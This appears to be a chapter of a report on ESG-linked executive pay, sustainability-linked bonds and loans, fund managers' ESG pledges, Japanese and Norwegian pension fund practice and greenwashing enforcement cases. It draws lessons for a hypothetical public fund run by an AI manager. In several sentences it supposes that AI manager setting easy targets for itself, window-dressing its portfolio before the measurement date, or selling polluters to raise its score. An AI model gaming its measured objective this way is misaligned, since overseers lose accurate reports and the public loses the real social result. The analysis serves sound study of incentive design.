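A company that breaks an environmental promise usually loses little, but some contracts attach money to the promise. A board can make part of the chief executive's bonus depend on the injury rate, and a bank can charge a borrower more interest for missing an emissions target. These contracts are the closest existing match to the fund's objective, J = R + λS, because someone had to choose a social measure and decide how much a better result is worth. Borrowers largely choose their own targets, and executives can influence the ones their boards set.

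### How a bonus with an ESG component works

Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance?*, read the pay disclosures of every company in the S&P 500 for the 2023 season. On average, salary made up about 10% of a chief executive's target pay, an annual cash bonus 18% and a long-term award, mostly in shares, 72%. About 63% of the companies used ESG targets, nearly always in the annual bonus.

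The usual formula multiplies a target bonus by a performance factor, which is 1 if the executive exactly meets the targets. Suppose the target bonus is $2 million and ESG has a weight of 20%, split equally between emissions and diversity. If the executive exactly meets the emissions target and beats the diversity target by half, the scores are 1 and 1.5, which average 1.25. The ESG part of the bonus then pays $2 million × 0.2 × 1.25 = $500,000.

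Many boards tie bonuses to ESG goals more loosely. According to figures cited by Stanford's Rock Center, 40% of companies with ESG goals in the annual bonus put them on a scorecard with other goals, 26% give them a set weight, 21% leave them to the board's discretion and 14% use them to adjust the final bonus up or down. A set weight generally creates the strongest incentive and discretion the weakest.

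Microsoft's board based 10% of Satya Nadella's $7.5 million target bonus for fiscal 2022 on culture, diversity and sustainability. It decided he had greatly exceeded expectations and paid 165% of that part, about $1.24 million. The next year it paid 110%, citing, among other reasons, that layoffs were conducted with "a focus on dignity and respect for the impacted employees".

These sums are small next to total pay. In Badawi and Bartlett's data, all the ESG targets in the annual bonus together affected about 2.5% of a chief executive's annual pay. European plans look similar. According to Mirova, about 60% of the European executives in one dataset had an ESG component in their pay by 2020, but Efing, Ehmann and colleagues found in *All Hat and No Cattle?* that most of the metrics were discretionary, carried little weight and added little risk to executives' pay. The weak metrics were common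 in large companies, particularly for their most visible executives, as we would expect if companies used them mainly for show.

Regions have started to diverge in their use of these metrics. In September 2025, the metrics were part of variable pay for 80% of European executives and 38% of North American executives, according to ISS's *E&S Metrics in Executive Remuneration*. IR Impact's *Executive pay metrics in S&P 500 shift away from broad ESG criteria* (2026) reports that S&P 500 companies are moving from broad ESG criteria to more targeted measures.

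### Targets that executives rarely miss

Badawi and Bartlett compared how often companies hit the ESG and financial targets in their annual bonus plans.

| | ESG targets | Financial targets |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a known result | 247 | 479 |
| Met or beat every target | 76% | 44% |
| Missed every target | 2% | 22% |

The individual ESG targets were probably easier to meet, either because the companies were good at ESG or because the targets were set low. A difference in the number of targets would not explain the gap, because a company with more targets is less likely to meet them all but also less likely to miss them all.

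Badawi and Bartlett found little sign that companies that met every ESG target had performed exceptionally. These companies did not have higher ESG scores beforehand, and their scores from S&P Global and Sustainalytics did not rise more afterwards. One of two comparisons using LSEG's scores showed a small gain. ESG scores are noisy, so this is weak evidence that the targets were easy.

Of the 59 companies that missed at least one target, 30 missed a safety target. US companies have to report injuries to a federal regulator under standard definitions, so a board cannot easily make a bad year look good. But safety targets are also common. In *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance*, Michaely, Schmid and Wang (2024) found them in 44% of US pay plans with environmental or social targets between 2006 and 2021, while fewer than 4%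 had emissions targets. Injury rates also vary by chance, so a company that aims to beat its recent average will often miss.

A bonus measure can be precise and still be badly chosen. The Smith School of Business' *ESG-based pay* reports that Marathon Petroleum's bonus plan counted the number of oil spills rather than their volume or severity, and that the company met its ESG targets. The plan therefore rewarded executives as much for preventing a small leak as for preventing a disastrous one.

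Outsiders often cannot tell how demanding a target was. The food company Mondelez reported that it was "at expected progress" on the number of women in leadership but did not disclose the target. *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examined 97 of the largest US companies, about half of which used ESG metrics in 2020. Almost none disclosed enough for outsiders to assess the goals.

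### What happens after companies add ESG pay

*Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2022) gives the most favourable account of ESG pay. In its international data, companies that adopted ESG pay improved on key ESG outcomes, but not financially. The paper concludes that the practice is not mainly window-dressing.

Gantchev, Giannetti and Hober (2024), in *Beyond ESG*, studied 10,636 companies in 34 countries and reached a much less favourable conclusion. Pay contracts tended to emphasise ESG topics on which the company had recently done well. Even where a metric was associated with better results on its own topic, overall environmental and social performance did not improve. That could reconcile the two studies, since a company may improve only what the bonus measures.

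Gantchev and colleagues think that boards add metrics largely to please shareholders, who vote on executive pay. Many shareholders follow the advice of ISS, which compares each company's pay with that of a peer group it selects by formula. Companies just inside a peer group's cut-off closely resemble those just outside it, yet boards were more likely to copy the metrics of those inside. Companies with more metrics of any kind, including financial ones, won more support in pay votes and faced fewer shareholder proposals.

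ESG metrics may still redirect some of executives' attention. In *ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation*, Agarwal, Gómez and colleagues (2025) found that the expected sensitivity of pay to standard financial metrics falls by about 20% after a company adds ESG metrics. Under the theory of how to reward competing tasks, a company should weaken its financial incentives in this way when the new task is hard to measure. The researchers' ProMarket article reports no matching change in near-term profits or share returns, so the weaker incentives did not obviously hurt shareholders.

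### Loans and bonds whose interest rate depends on a target

A company can spend the money from a sustainability-linked loan or bond on anything, but it sets a target for a particular measure and a date for meeting it. If it misses the target, a bond's interest rate usually rises for the rest of the term. A loan's rate can also fall if the company meets the target.

In July 2026, Tesco announced that it had met the greenhouse gas target tied to €750 million of its bonds maturing in 2029. It needed to reach 60% on the measure and reached 68%, so the interest rate stayed at 0.375%, according to Tesco's *Satisfaction of 2029 ESG Note GHG KPI Condition*.

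The Italian power company Enel, the largest issuer of these bonds, missed its 2023 target for emissions per unit of electricity. It blamed extra coal generation after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector*. The miss raised the interest rate by 0.25 percentage points on ten bonds worth about $11 billion. BNN Bloomberg (2024) puts the cost at around €25 million a year. The penalty on Enel's bank loans was only 0.05 percentage points, and Enel had borrowed very little of the money available under them.

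Bondholders gain when a company misses its target, because the company must pay them a higher coupon as a penalty. On the day Enel's increase was announced, one of the affected bonds outperformed a comparable bond without the penalty, according to Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. A public fund that owned both Enel's shares and its bonds would be paying the penalty to itself, so the contract would give it hardly any reason to care about the target.

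### The penalty compared with the cost of the target

*The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple model to show that these bonds induce a company to work toward the target only if the penalty for missing it is large enough relative to the cost of meeting it.

Suppose a cement company borrows €500 million for ten years and promises to cut its emissions by the end of year six. If it fails, its interest rate rises by 25 basis points, which costs €1.25 million a year, or €5 million over the remaining four years. Meeting the target would require a new kiln costing €20 million, so the company saves €15 million by missing it. The penalty would have to be 100 basis points to match the cost of the kiln.

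If the kiln also saves €17 million in fuel, its net cost falls to €3 million, and the €5 million penalty is enough to change the company's decision. If it saved €22 million in fuel, the company would buy it without any bond. The contract therefore affects only projects with a net cost between zero and €5 million, and that range depends heavily on the detailed terms.

| Terms of the €500 million bond | Total penalty for missing the target |
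|---|---|
| Target date at the end of year 3 | €8.75 million |
| Target date at the end of year 6 | €5 million |
| Target date at the end of year 9 | €1.25 million |
| Company repays the bond early, at the end of year 6 | Nothing, unless early repayment carries a charge |

*Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022) examined 208 bonds issued by the end of 2021. The target date came on average 57% of the way through the term when the interest rate would rise if the company missed its target, but only 36% of the way through when the rate would fall if the company met it. An early date favours the company in the second case.

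Bonds with larger penalties also had later dates, by 11% of the bond's term for each extra 25 basis points. On a ten-year bond, doubling the penalty from 25 to 50 basis points would therefore raise the total cost of missing the target by only about half. Companies with high carbon emissions were more likely to choose late dates.

Companies can also avoid penalties on sustainability-linked bonds by repaying them early. BloombergNEF, a research firm, found that companies could redeem a quarter of these bonds before any penalty applied, according to InvestmentNews' *ESG-linked bonds add clauses that let them escape financial penalties*. Some contracts also let the company adjust its targets. The European Commission must report by 21 December 2026 on whether to regulate the bonds (de Witte, 2026, *Is it time to regulate sustainability-linked bonds?*).

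Researchers disagree about how much companies save by issuing sustainability-linked bonds. Ul Haq and Doumbia cite an estimate by Kölbel and Lambillon that issuers paid 29.2 basis points less than on ordinary bonds, while the average penalty for missing a target was 26.6. On those figures, a company could pay the penalty and still save money. *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (Feldhütter and colleagues, 2024) puts the benefit of the label at only 1–2 basis points.

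Berrada and colleagues argue that part of the larger saving is an illusion, because investors accept a lower starting rate in return for a possible penalty payment. But a penalty of 26.6 basis points that applies for 43% of the term is worth at most about 11 basis points a year over the whole term, so it cannot account for all of a 29-point saving. The size of the saving affects a company's decision to issue the bond, but not its later decision about the kiln, because the company keeps the saving either way.

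### How hard the targets are

Feldhütter and colleagues estimate that the average probability of missing a target is between 14% and 39%, and conclude that companies set easy targets. But a high chance of success doesn't prove that a target is easy, because the company may have to make a substantial investment to get that chance. The cement company, for example, will almost certainly meet its target once it has bought the kiln.

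Another test is whether the targets are strict enough to meet global climate goals. The Climate Bonds Initiative, a nonprofit, found that more than 80% of 768 bonds did not align with those goals (InvestmentNews, *Sustainability-linked bond market worth $280B isn't working*, 2024). A target that fails this test can still make a company do more than it had planned.

Enough companies have missed targets to show that some contracts do bind. GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good* cites the Greek utility Public Power Corp and the Polish refiner PKN Orlen. The Italian utility A2A promised 3 gigawatts of renewable capacity but reached 2.6, so it had to pay an extra 25 basis points of interest, according to Net Zero Investor's *A2A misses SLB target, triggers 25bps coupon step-up*.

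Those penalties may lead issuers to set easier targets next time. After a string of misses, issuers will set "more realistic ambitions", according to IPE's *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough*. A borrower that sets its own target can avoid a penalty by promising less, which costs it nothing if investors do not demand a higher rate for an easy target. An AI manager that proposed its own social targets would have the same reason to choose easy ones.

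### What borrowers do afterwards

The best case for the bonds comes from Berrada and colleagues, who compared issuers with other companies before and after the bonds came out. Issuers went on to cut their carbon intensity about seven percentage points a year faster, a large difference when the average rate of reduction is about 6%. But companies that already planned to cut emissions had the most reason to issue these bonds, so the bonds may not have caused the whole difference. Selling a polluting plant could also lower a company's carbon intensity.

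Evidence on loans is mostly less encouraging. In *ESG Lending*, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied loans from 2016 to 2021. In about 37% of them, the public could not see a measurable target or how it affected the loan's terms. Borrowers with public terms maintained their already good ESG scores but did not improve them, while borrowers with hidden terms got significantly worse. Because raters disagree so much, the researchers also checked emissions and got similar results.

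Borrowers paid up to 18 basis points more for these loans than for comparable ordinary ones, mainly in fees, which suggests they valued the label. Borrowers with hidden terms were also less likely to use their credit lines, and if a company never draws on the credit, neither the reward nor the penalty applies.

Other studies differ on whether borrowers improve. Kim, Kumar and colleagues cite one that found better ESG performance among European borrowers and another that found no improvement. *Are sustainability-linked loans designed to effectively incentivize corporate sustainability?* also found no significant improvement and concluded that only some of the loans' measures created credible incentives.

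Banks have had their own reasons to offer the loans. Early lenders attracted more deposits, but later lenders lost deposits as concern about greenwashing grew, according to *Who benefits from sustainability-linked loans* (2026).

### Contract features that go with real change

Michaely and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on contract design. They read more than 30,000 US pay disclosures and found that about 41% of schemes were explicit, meaning they had at least one numerical target and a fixed formula linking the result to pay. Companies with explicit emissions targets had 20% lower emissions intensity, while those with vague emissions targets did no better than companies with none.

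The same pattern held for other outcomes that are easy to measure, such as injuries. On topics like staff development, both explicit and vague schemes were associated with better results, but the researchers had to rely on raters' scores, which may rise as readily for a new policy as for a better workplace. Vague schemes on such topics were also associated with 6.4% higher pay for the chief executive, which better performance did not explain.

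These are associations, and a board may be more willing to set a numerical target when it already expects emissions to fall. In a separate test using overall environmental and social scores, companies began to improve only after they introduced the schemes, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Explicit emissions targets are also rare where they would matter most, with only 7.5% of the 50 largest emitters using them.

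Borrowers with public debt terms behaved better than those with hidden ones, and the penalty for missing a target has to be large enough and come early enough to change a decision. Investors may reward companies that accept such terms. *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq, 2026) found that bonds with more enforceable terms carried somewhat lower interest rates relative to the same issuer's ordinary bonds, but the estimates weakened under stricter matching.

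Companies and investors have largely avoided using ESG ratings as targets. Fewer than 1% of the pay schemes that Michaely and colleagues studied used them. The first sustainability-linked bonds often used ratings, but later issuers switched to measures such as carbon emissions because of doubts about the ratings' transparency and accuracy. A public fund that used average ESG ratings for S would adopt a target that this market has mostly abandoned.

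## Fund managers: stated aims compared with holdings

An AI manager would take over a job that people now do at banks, pension funds and investment firms. The human managers choose among rated companies, and many promise clients or the public that they will choose responsibly. Researchers can compare that promise with the portfolio, because many funds must disclose what they own.

### When the score changes and the company does not

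Sustainalytics also reversed its scale when it introduced its rating of unmanaged risk, which led some downgraded companies to buy carbon offsets. Scores still ran from 0 to 100, but a high score was now bad instead of good. The new rating also compared a company with all companies, not just those in its own industry. Subscribers could see the new scores from September 2018. Two free websites, Morningstar and Yahoo Finance, switched to them in October 2019, and the average score they showed for US-listed companies fell from about 51 to 30.

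| | Old score (high is good) | New score (low is good) | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 75 | 13.8 | Low risk |
| Shell | 75 | 34 | High risk |

Herman Miller, which makes office furniture, had the largest numerical drop of 2,310 companies, although it had moved from third place to first.

Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon (2022), in *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance*, found that companies whose scores fell by one extra standard deviation had monthly share returns about 1.08 percentage points lower over the next few months, after adjusting for standard risk factors. The result was much the same for companies whose ranking had stayed level or improved, so some investors seem to have misread the reversal of the scale as bad news. The effect had disappeared by February 2020.

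Small investors probably caused most of it. On the trading app Robinhood, the number of people holding a share fell most for companies whose scores had dropped most. Institutions and mutual funds did not noticeably change their holdings, but short sellers, who profit when prices fall, bet against the shares that small investors were buying. Downgraded companies bought back some of their own shares.

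This doesn't show that institutions ignore ratings, because they had been able to see the new scores for a year. Kim, Li and Wu found that downgraded companies won back institutional investors as their rankings recovered.

Dumitrescu, Tarnaud and Zakriya studied MSCI's earlier move to industry-specific indicators, after it bought KLD in 2010, which raised some companies' scores and lowered others'. Upgraded companies gained individual shareholders. The researchers put the gain at about 26% in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Methodological Changes in ESG Ratings Influence Investors*, but Esade's *ESG ratings shape markets* gives 16.9%. Downgraded companies did not lose individual shareholders, and institutions again barely reacted. The study covers 2001 to 2018, so other differences between the groups had longer to build up than in the months after October 2019.

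An AI manager could make the small investors' mistake on a much larger scale. If S were the average score on Yahoo Finance, the switch would have rewarded the manager for replacing Microsoft with Shell, and even more for replacing it with ExxonMobil, which scored 40.5. Somebody would soon notice the reversed scale, but the change from comparisons within industries to comparisons across them is easier to miss, and it would also have altered which companies raise S.

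Fund managers have a commercial reason to watch sustainability ratings. In 2016 Morningstar began awarding funds one to five globes for the sustainability of their holdings. *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (Hartzmark and Sussman, 2019) found that more than $24 billion flowed into US funds with the top rating, while more than $12 billion left those with the lowest. *Sustainability or Performance?* (Gantchev, Giannetti and Li, 2024) found that funds then bought highly rated shares to earn more globes. Those purchases performed badly, and funds eventually stopped trying to earn globes, which no longer attracted money.

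Parise and Rubin, in *Green Window Dressing*, found signs that funds buy highly rated shares shortly before they must disclose their holdings and sell them soon afterwards. Similarly, if the public measured S every 31 December, an AI manager could hold a different portfolio for the rest of the year.

### Investors who sign a pledge

The UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment, launched in 2006, are six voluntary commitments. Signatories promise, among other things, to consider ESG issues when they invest and to raise them with the companies they own. By 2021, signatories managed about $120 trillion.

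*Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) compares the ESG scores of companies held by signatories of the Principles for Responsible Investment with those of companies held by other institutions. Outside the United States, signatories held better-rated companies. American signatories' holdings were rated no better than those of non-signatories, and were rated worse if the signatory had recently underperformed, served retail clients or signed late. Companies' scores also did not improve after American signatories invested in them. The researchers attribute the American results to commercial incentives, a less mature ESG market, and uncertainty about whether a manager's legal duty to clients allows ESG investing.

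Kim and Yoon (2023), in *Analyzing Active Fund Managers' Commitment to ESG*, studied actively managed US funds whose managers signed the United Nations Principles for Responsible Investment. After signing, the funds attracted more money from clients, but on average their ESG scores did not rise and their returns fell. A small number of funds did improve their scores.

Both studies judge portfolios by ESG ratings, which can be unfair to an investor who tries to change companies. If a signatory buys shares in a badly rated cement maker and persuades it to replace its kiln, the signatory's portfolio score drops on the day of the purchase and may take years to recover. Bams and van der Kroft later took a similar view, that such holdings support companies in transition. But trying to change companies would not explain why late signatories and those with retail clients had the worst scores.

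### ESG funds and their managers' other funds

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), in *Do ESG Funds Make Stakeholder-Friendly Investments?*, used official records as well as ratings. They examined 147 US mutual funds that called themselves ESG funds and 2,428 that did not, from 2010 to 2018. They compared funds from the same management company in the same year, so differences between management companies cannot explain the results.

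Companies in ESG funds had worse records of complying with labour and environmental laws than companies in the same managers' other funds. They also emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue, although they were more likely to disclose their emissions. The ESG funds had higher ESG scores, but those scores correlated with how much companies disclosed, not with their legal records or actual emissions. The ESG funds also charged higher fees and had lower returns.

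Legal records are also an imperfect measure, because inspectors find only some violations and a large company has more sites for them to visit. The carbon result is harder to dismiss on these grounds because it adjusts for revenue, though it may partly reflect which industries the funds chose.

Curtis, Fisch and Robertson (2021) reached a more favourable view in *Do ESG Mutual Funds Deliver on Their Promises?* In their data, ESG funds held companies with higher scores from several raters, voted differently from other funds and did not cost more. *Walk the Talk* (Dikolli and colleagues, 2022) also found that ESG funds were more likely to support shareholders' environmental and social proposals.

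The studies disagree about fees and returns. They disagree much less about holdings than their conclusions suggest, because Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found higher ESG scores among the companies the funds held. A regulator would have little reason to penalise a fund that promises to buy highly rated companies and does so. But a client who wanted lower emissions may still get a portfolio with higher emissions.

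### Whether moving money to clean companies reduces emissions

Even a fund with perfect emissions data might do harm by selling polluters. Hartzmark and Shue (2022), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, argue that it can raise total emissions. Their central measure is a company's impact elasticity:

impact elasticity = change in the company's environmental impact ÷ change in its cost of capital

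The cost of capital is the return that investors and lenders demand. If green investors avoid a polluter, it has to offer a higher return to attract other investors. That makes long-term projects, including cleaner equipment, less attractive.

Suppose a power company could spend €100 million on equipment that saves €12 million a year indefinitely. At a 10% cost of capital, those savings are worth 12 ÷ 0.10 = €120 million, so the company buys the equipment. At 13%, they are worth only about €92 million, so it keeps running the old plant, which brings in cash now.

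Hartzmark and Shue found that dirty companies became dirtier when finance became more expensive for them, while clean companies hardly changed when finance became cheaper. An insurer with a few offices, for example, has almost no emissions to cut. In their sample, the average dirty company emitted 261 times as much as a clean company of the same size, so a 1% increase in its emissions outweighs eliminating all of the clean company's.

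Suppose a fund has half its money in each of two equal-sized companies with that ratio, then moves all of it to the clean one. Suppose also that the cheaper finance cuts the clean company's emissions by 10%, and the more expensive finance raises the dirty company's by 2%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean company's emissions | 1 | 0.9 |
| Dirty company's emissions | 261 | 266.2 |
| Total emissions | 262 | 267.1 |
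| Average for the fund's holdings | 131 | 0.9 |

The fund can report a reduction of more than 99%, although total emissions have risen by 2%.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2021) argue in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that selling shares affects the cost of capital too little to change companies' decisions, because other investors readily buy what green investors sell. If so, selling does little harm or good. This is less reassuring for a fund that owns much of an economy, since there may not be enough other buyers.

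Larger changes in finance may have the opposite effect to the one Hartzmark and Shue describe. *Can Finance Save the World?* (Green and Vallee, 2022) examines banks that stopped lending to coal companies. The affected companies borrowed less and were more likely to close coal plants. A polluter may postpone its clean-up if finance becomes slightly more expensive, but it may have to shrink if it cannot borrow at all. Whether total emissions fall depends on who supplies the electricity instead.

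By contrast, Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2022) argue in *Socially Responsible Divestment* that a polluter has a reason to improve if investors will buy its shares once it becomes cleaner than its rivals. In their model, this often works better than excluding the whole industry. Hartzmark and Shue accept that incentives could work this way, but find that dirty companies currently gain very little financially from cleaning up. Investors tend to reward percentage cuts in emissions, so a clean company can earn as much credit for a trivial reduction in tonnes as a dirty company earns for a much larger one.

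Hartzmark and Shue's measure also leaves out how a company's products affect emissions elsewhere. A solar panel maker that gets cheaper finance and doubles its output may emit more itself while helping its customers emit much less. Their result is therefore more convincing for a choice between an insurer and an existing cement works than for investment in new clean technology.

For a public fund, the argument favours keeping the polluter and paying for the new equipment. Kahn and colleagues found that companies cut emissions when green pension funds owned more of their shares, which also supports keeping the polluter. But an S based on the average emissions of the fund's holdings would reward the AI manager for selling it.

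### Japan: choosing an index

Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF), one of the largest pension funds in the world, is allowed to invest only for the benefit of pension recipients. It therefore justifies its ESG work as a way to protect long-term returns. In the objective J = R + λS, λ is officially zero, so social results count only if they affect R.

The GPIF pursues them mainly through its choice of index, the list of companies and weights that a passive fund copies. In 2017 it chose three ESG indices for Japanese shares and initially put about ¥1 trillion into them. Two covered ESG broadly, one from FTSE and one from MSCI, and the third favoured companies that employ and promote women. In 2018 it added indices that give more weight to companies with low carbon emissions relative to their revenue. Outside managers hold the shares, and the GPIF expects them to vote and to discuss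 ESG issues with companies.

These indices mostly shift money between companies instead of excluding whole industries, which is closer to what Edmans and colleagues recommend.

An earlier Japanese index suggests how companies might respond. The JPX-Nikkei 400, launched in 2014, selected companies partly on an actual financial result, return on equity, which is profit divided by shareholders' capital. Chattopadhyay, Shaffer and Wang (2020), in *Governance through Shame and Aspiration*, found that companies competing for a place raised their return on equity considerably, partly because their managers wanted the status. Profit margins improved, but some of the improvement came from spending less on research and development, which the index did not measure.

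### Norway: excluding companies

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the Oil Fund, owns shares in more than 7,000 companies, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (Norwegian School of Economics, 2026). Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of the central bank that runs the fund, says it aims for the highest possible return with acceptable risk. The finance ministry's mandate also bases its responsible investment work on a long-term goal that the companies it invests in become compatible with global net zero emissions.

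The fund pursues that goal by talking to companies and voting at their meetings. It is a minority shareholder and says it does not dictate operational decisions. The hypothetical fund could own a majority stake in many companies, which would give it more power to bring about change and to fake it.

Norway has set ethical limits on how its sovereign wealth fund pursues returns, instead of adding a social goal to the fund's objective. Under rules that applied until November 2025, an independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended exclusions, and Norges Bank made the final decision. Companies could be excluded for their products, such as tobacco and nuclear weapons, or for their conduct, such as serious human rights abuses, severe environmental damage and corruption.

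According to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, Norges Bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's advice in those years and readmitted 20. By the end of 2025 the bank had excluded another 65 because of coal, which did not require a recommendation.

The coal rule at first applied to companies that based more than 30% of their business on coal. A miner at 35% could get below that threshold by buying a copper mine, without digging up any less coal. In 2019 Norway added absolute limits, which Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, gives as 20 million tonnes of coal mined a year or 10,000 megawatts of coal power capacity. A company above those limits could no longer avoid the rule by buying a copper mine, though it might still do so by selling a coal mine.

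A separate rule allows exclusion for unacceptably high greenhouse gas emissions but sets no numerical threshold. Only four companies, all Canadian, have been excluded under it. The lack of a threshold may be one reason there are so few, although coal companies are also easier to identify.

The Council reports that companies' strategies for preventing abuses are not necessarily put into practice, so it asks for action plans, reports from whistleblowers and evidence that measures are in place. It has also hired consultants to investigate factories and plantations. These investigations are slow, and sometimes too dangerous to carry out where conditions are worst.

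### Norway's rules after 2025

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global caused a dispute in 2025 by holding stakes in Israeli companies linked to the destruction of Gaza (News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026). Parliament then voted 85 to 17 to suspend the ethical guidelines so that the fund could remain a "broad, global index fund" (European Pensions, *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*). The government has also warned that others may see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy (Norwegian government, *The Government Pension Fund 2026*, 2026).

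Interim rules took effect on 7 November 2025. They keep the old criteria, but the Council can no longer recommend excluding a company or placing it under observation. It sends Norges Bank a risk assessment instead, and the bank decides whether to talk to the company, vote against its board or sell the shares. The Council does not publish these assessments, so outsiders cannot compare them with the bank's actions.

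A government-appointed committee proposed a permanent replacement on 15 October 2026. The Council would remain independent but would not recommend a measure. Norges Bank would normally try to influence a company first and exclude it if that failed. The public would still learn which companies the fund excludes and why. The coal and climate rules would not change.

The committee would also let the fund invest in makers of nuclear weapons if they are based in an allied country that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as a nuclear-weapon state. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg calls the current ban a paradox, because Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent. A Green politician called the proposal "completely crazy". Better data would not settle this disagreement, since both sides know what the companies make.

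Tveitdal reports another proposal that would allow financial considerations to outweigh ethical ones in some cases. Under a strict exclusion rule, no return is high enough to justify owning the company. If return can outweigh ethics, the bank has to decide how much return is enough, in effect choosing a λ case by case. Amnesty International's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* argues that the proposals could seriously weaken independent scrutiny of human rights and reduce transparency.

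The committee's report will now go to public consultation, and the government will then make its own proposal to parliament. The interim rules apply until a new framework is in place.

### AI in Norway's fund

The Norwegian fund already uses AI to look for social and environmental risks. A spokesperson told TradeArabia that the team monitoring ESG risk began using Anthropic's Claude in its daily work in November 2024. Bloomberg's *Norway Wealth Fund CEO Says AI Ends the Need for Climate Hires* (2025) reports that the fund also plans to use AI to "extract signals from company dialogues" and improve its investment decisions.

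When the fund's benchmark index adds companies, the fund has to check many of them quickly. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the fund has used language models since 2025 to scan public information about every company on the day it enters the share portfolio. Within 24 hours, the models flag possible links to problems such as forced labour, corruption or fraud. The fund says it has several times sold shares in flagged companies before the wider market reacted.

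Selling early protects the fund from a fall in the share price but does not help the forced labourers, who still work for the company after another investor buys the shares. A list of successful sales also does not show how many abuses the models missed or how many companies they flagged wrongly.

The models can find only what somebody has written down. The Council says the media often overlook poor working conditions because such conditions are common and socially accepted. Abuses that the Council's consultants found by investigating factories might never appear in a search of public information. The Council also says AI makes information easier both to gather and to manipulate. A company that expects a language model to read about it has a reason to publish reassuring documents.

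## Court and regulatory cases against greenwashing

A fund manager whose portfolio does not match its promises may be breaking the law. Researchers who study fund holdings mostly compare averages across many funds, but a regulator has to prove that a particular firm did something wrong. To do so, it can demand internal emails and other documents that researchers never see.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, brought cases against five asset managers between 2022 and 2024. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) won three cases in the Federal Court. In 2025, Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS, a fund manager controlled by Deutsche Bank.

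| Manager and year | Promise or policy | What the authorities found | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNY Mellon, 2022 | Every investment in certain funds had passed an ESG quality review | Many had no review score when the funds bought them | $1.5 million |
| Goldman Sachs, 2022 | Staff had to complete an ESG questionnaire before choosing a company | Staff completed many of them afterwards | $4 million |
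| DWS, 2023 (US) | ESG was in its "DNA" | Staff did not follow parts of its ESG policy | $19 million |
| DWS, 2025 (Germany) | It was a "leader" in ESG | The claim did not match reality | €25 million |
| WisdomTree, 2024 | Three funds avoided fossil fuels and tobacco | They held coal, gas and tobacco-selling companies | $4 million |
| Mercer, 2024 | "Sustainable Plus" options avoided alcohol, gambling and fossil fuels | They held all three | A$11.3 million |
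| Vanguard, 2024 | It screened an "ethically conscious" bond fund | About 74% of the fund was unscreened | A$12.9 million |
| Active Super, 2025 | It had eliminated gambling, coal mining and oil tar sands | It held all three, partly through other funds | A$10.5 million |
| Invesco, 2024 | 70–94% of its parent company's assets were "ESG integrated" | Much of this money was in index funds that ignored ESG | $17.5 million |

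Staff at BNY Mellon, Goldman Sachs and DWS did not always follow their own firm's ESG process. The SEC did not have to decide whether the firms would have picked better companies if staff had followed it.

WisdomTree, Mercer and Active Super held investments they had said they would avoid. This is the easiest kind of greenwashing to prove, because an investigator can compare a list of exclusions with a list of holdings. Customers rarely make that comparison. Mercer marketed its investment options to people "deeply committed to sustainability", but the Australian consumer group CHOICE said those people would have found it hard to know what the options contained. WisdomTree had relied on outside data that missed some companies, but this did not excuse it. Active Super argued that customers would not count shares it owned through pooled funds as its holdings, but the court disagreed.

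Invesco had no written definition of its "ESG integrated" label, so its staff had no fixed test for which assets to count.

### DWS

DWS's US subsidiary marketed itself as a leader in ESG, with specific policies for considering ESG factors in its investment research. According to ESG Today's *Deutsche Bank’s DWS Fined $27 Million for Greenwashing*, DWS's former sustainability chief, Desiree Fixler, alleged in August 2021 that the group's annual report misrepresented how much money it invested using these factors. On 31 May 2022, about 50 officials from the prosecutor's office, the financial regulator and the federal criminal police searched the offices of DWS and Deutsche Bank (Hetzner, 2022). DWS's chief executive resigned the next day.

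The US case ended first. According to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023), DWS failed to carry out parts of its ESG policy adequately from August 2018 until late 2021. It also lacked proper procedures for checking that its public statements about ESG were accurate. DWS paid $19 million without admitting or denying the findings. The other $6 million in the title was for unrelated failures to guard against money laundering.

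Frankfurt prosecutors searched DWS again in 2024 and fined it €25 million in April 2025. They found that it had misled investors between 2020 and 2023 with "aggressive" advertising, according to The Irish Times' *Deutsche Bank’s asset manager fined €25mn over greenwashing scandal* (2025). That period extends well past Fixler's allegations. The prosecutors objected to the words "leader" and "an integral part of our DNA", which AFP's *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025) quotes. Many people would consider these phrases ordinary advertising.

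According to ESG Dive, the German fine was for a "negligent infringement", which does not require intent to deceive. DWS did not appeal and admitted that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant" (Claims Journal's *Deutsche Bank’s DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case* (2025)). Because DWS settled in one country and accepted a fine in the other, no trial tested the evidence in public.

### Vanguard's "ethically conscious" bonds

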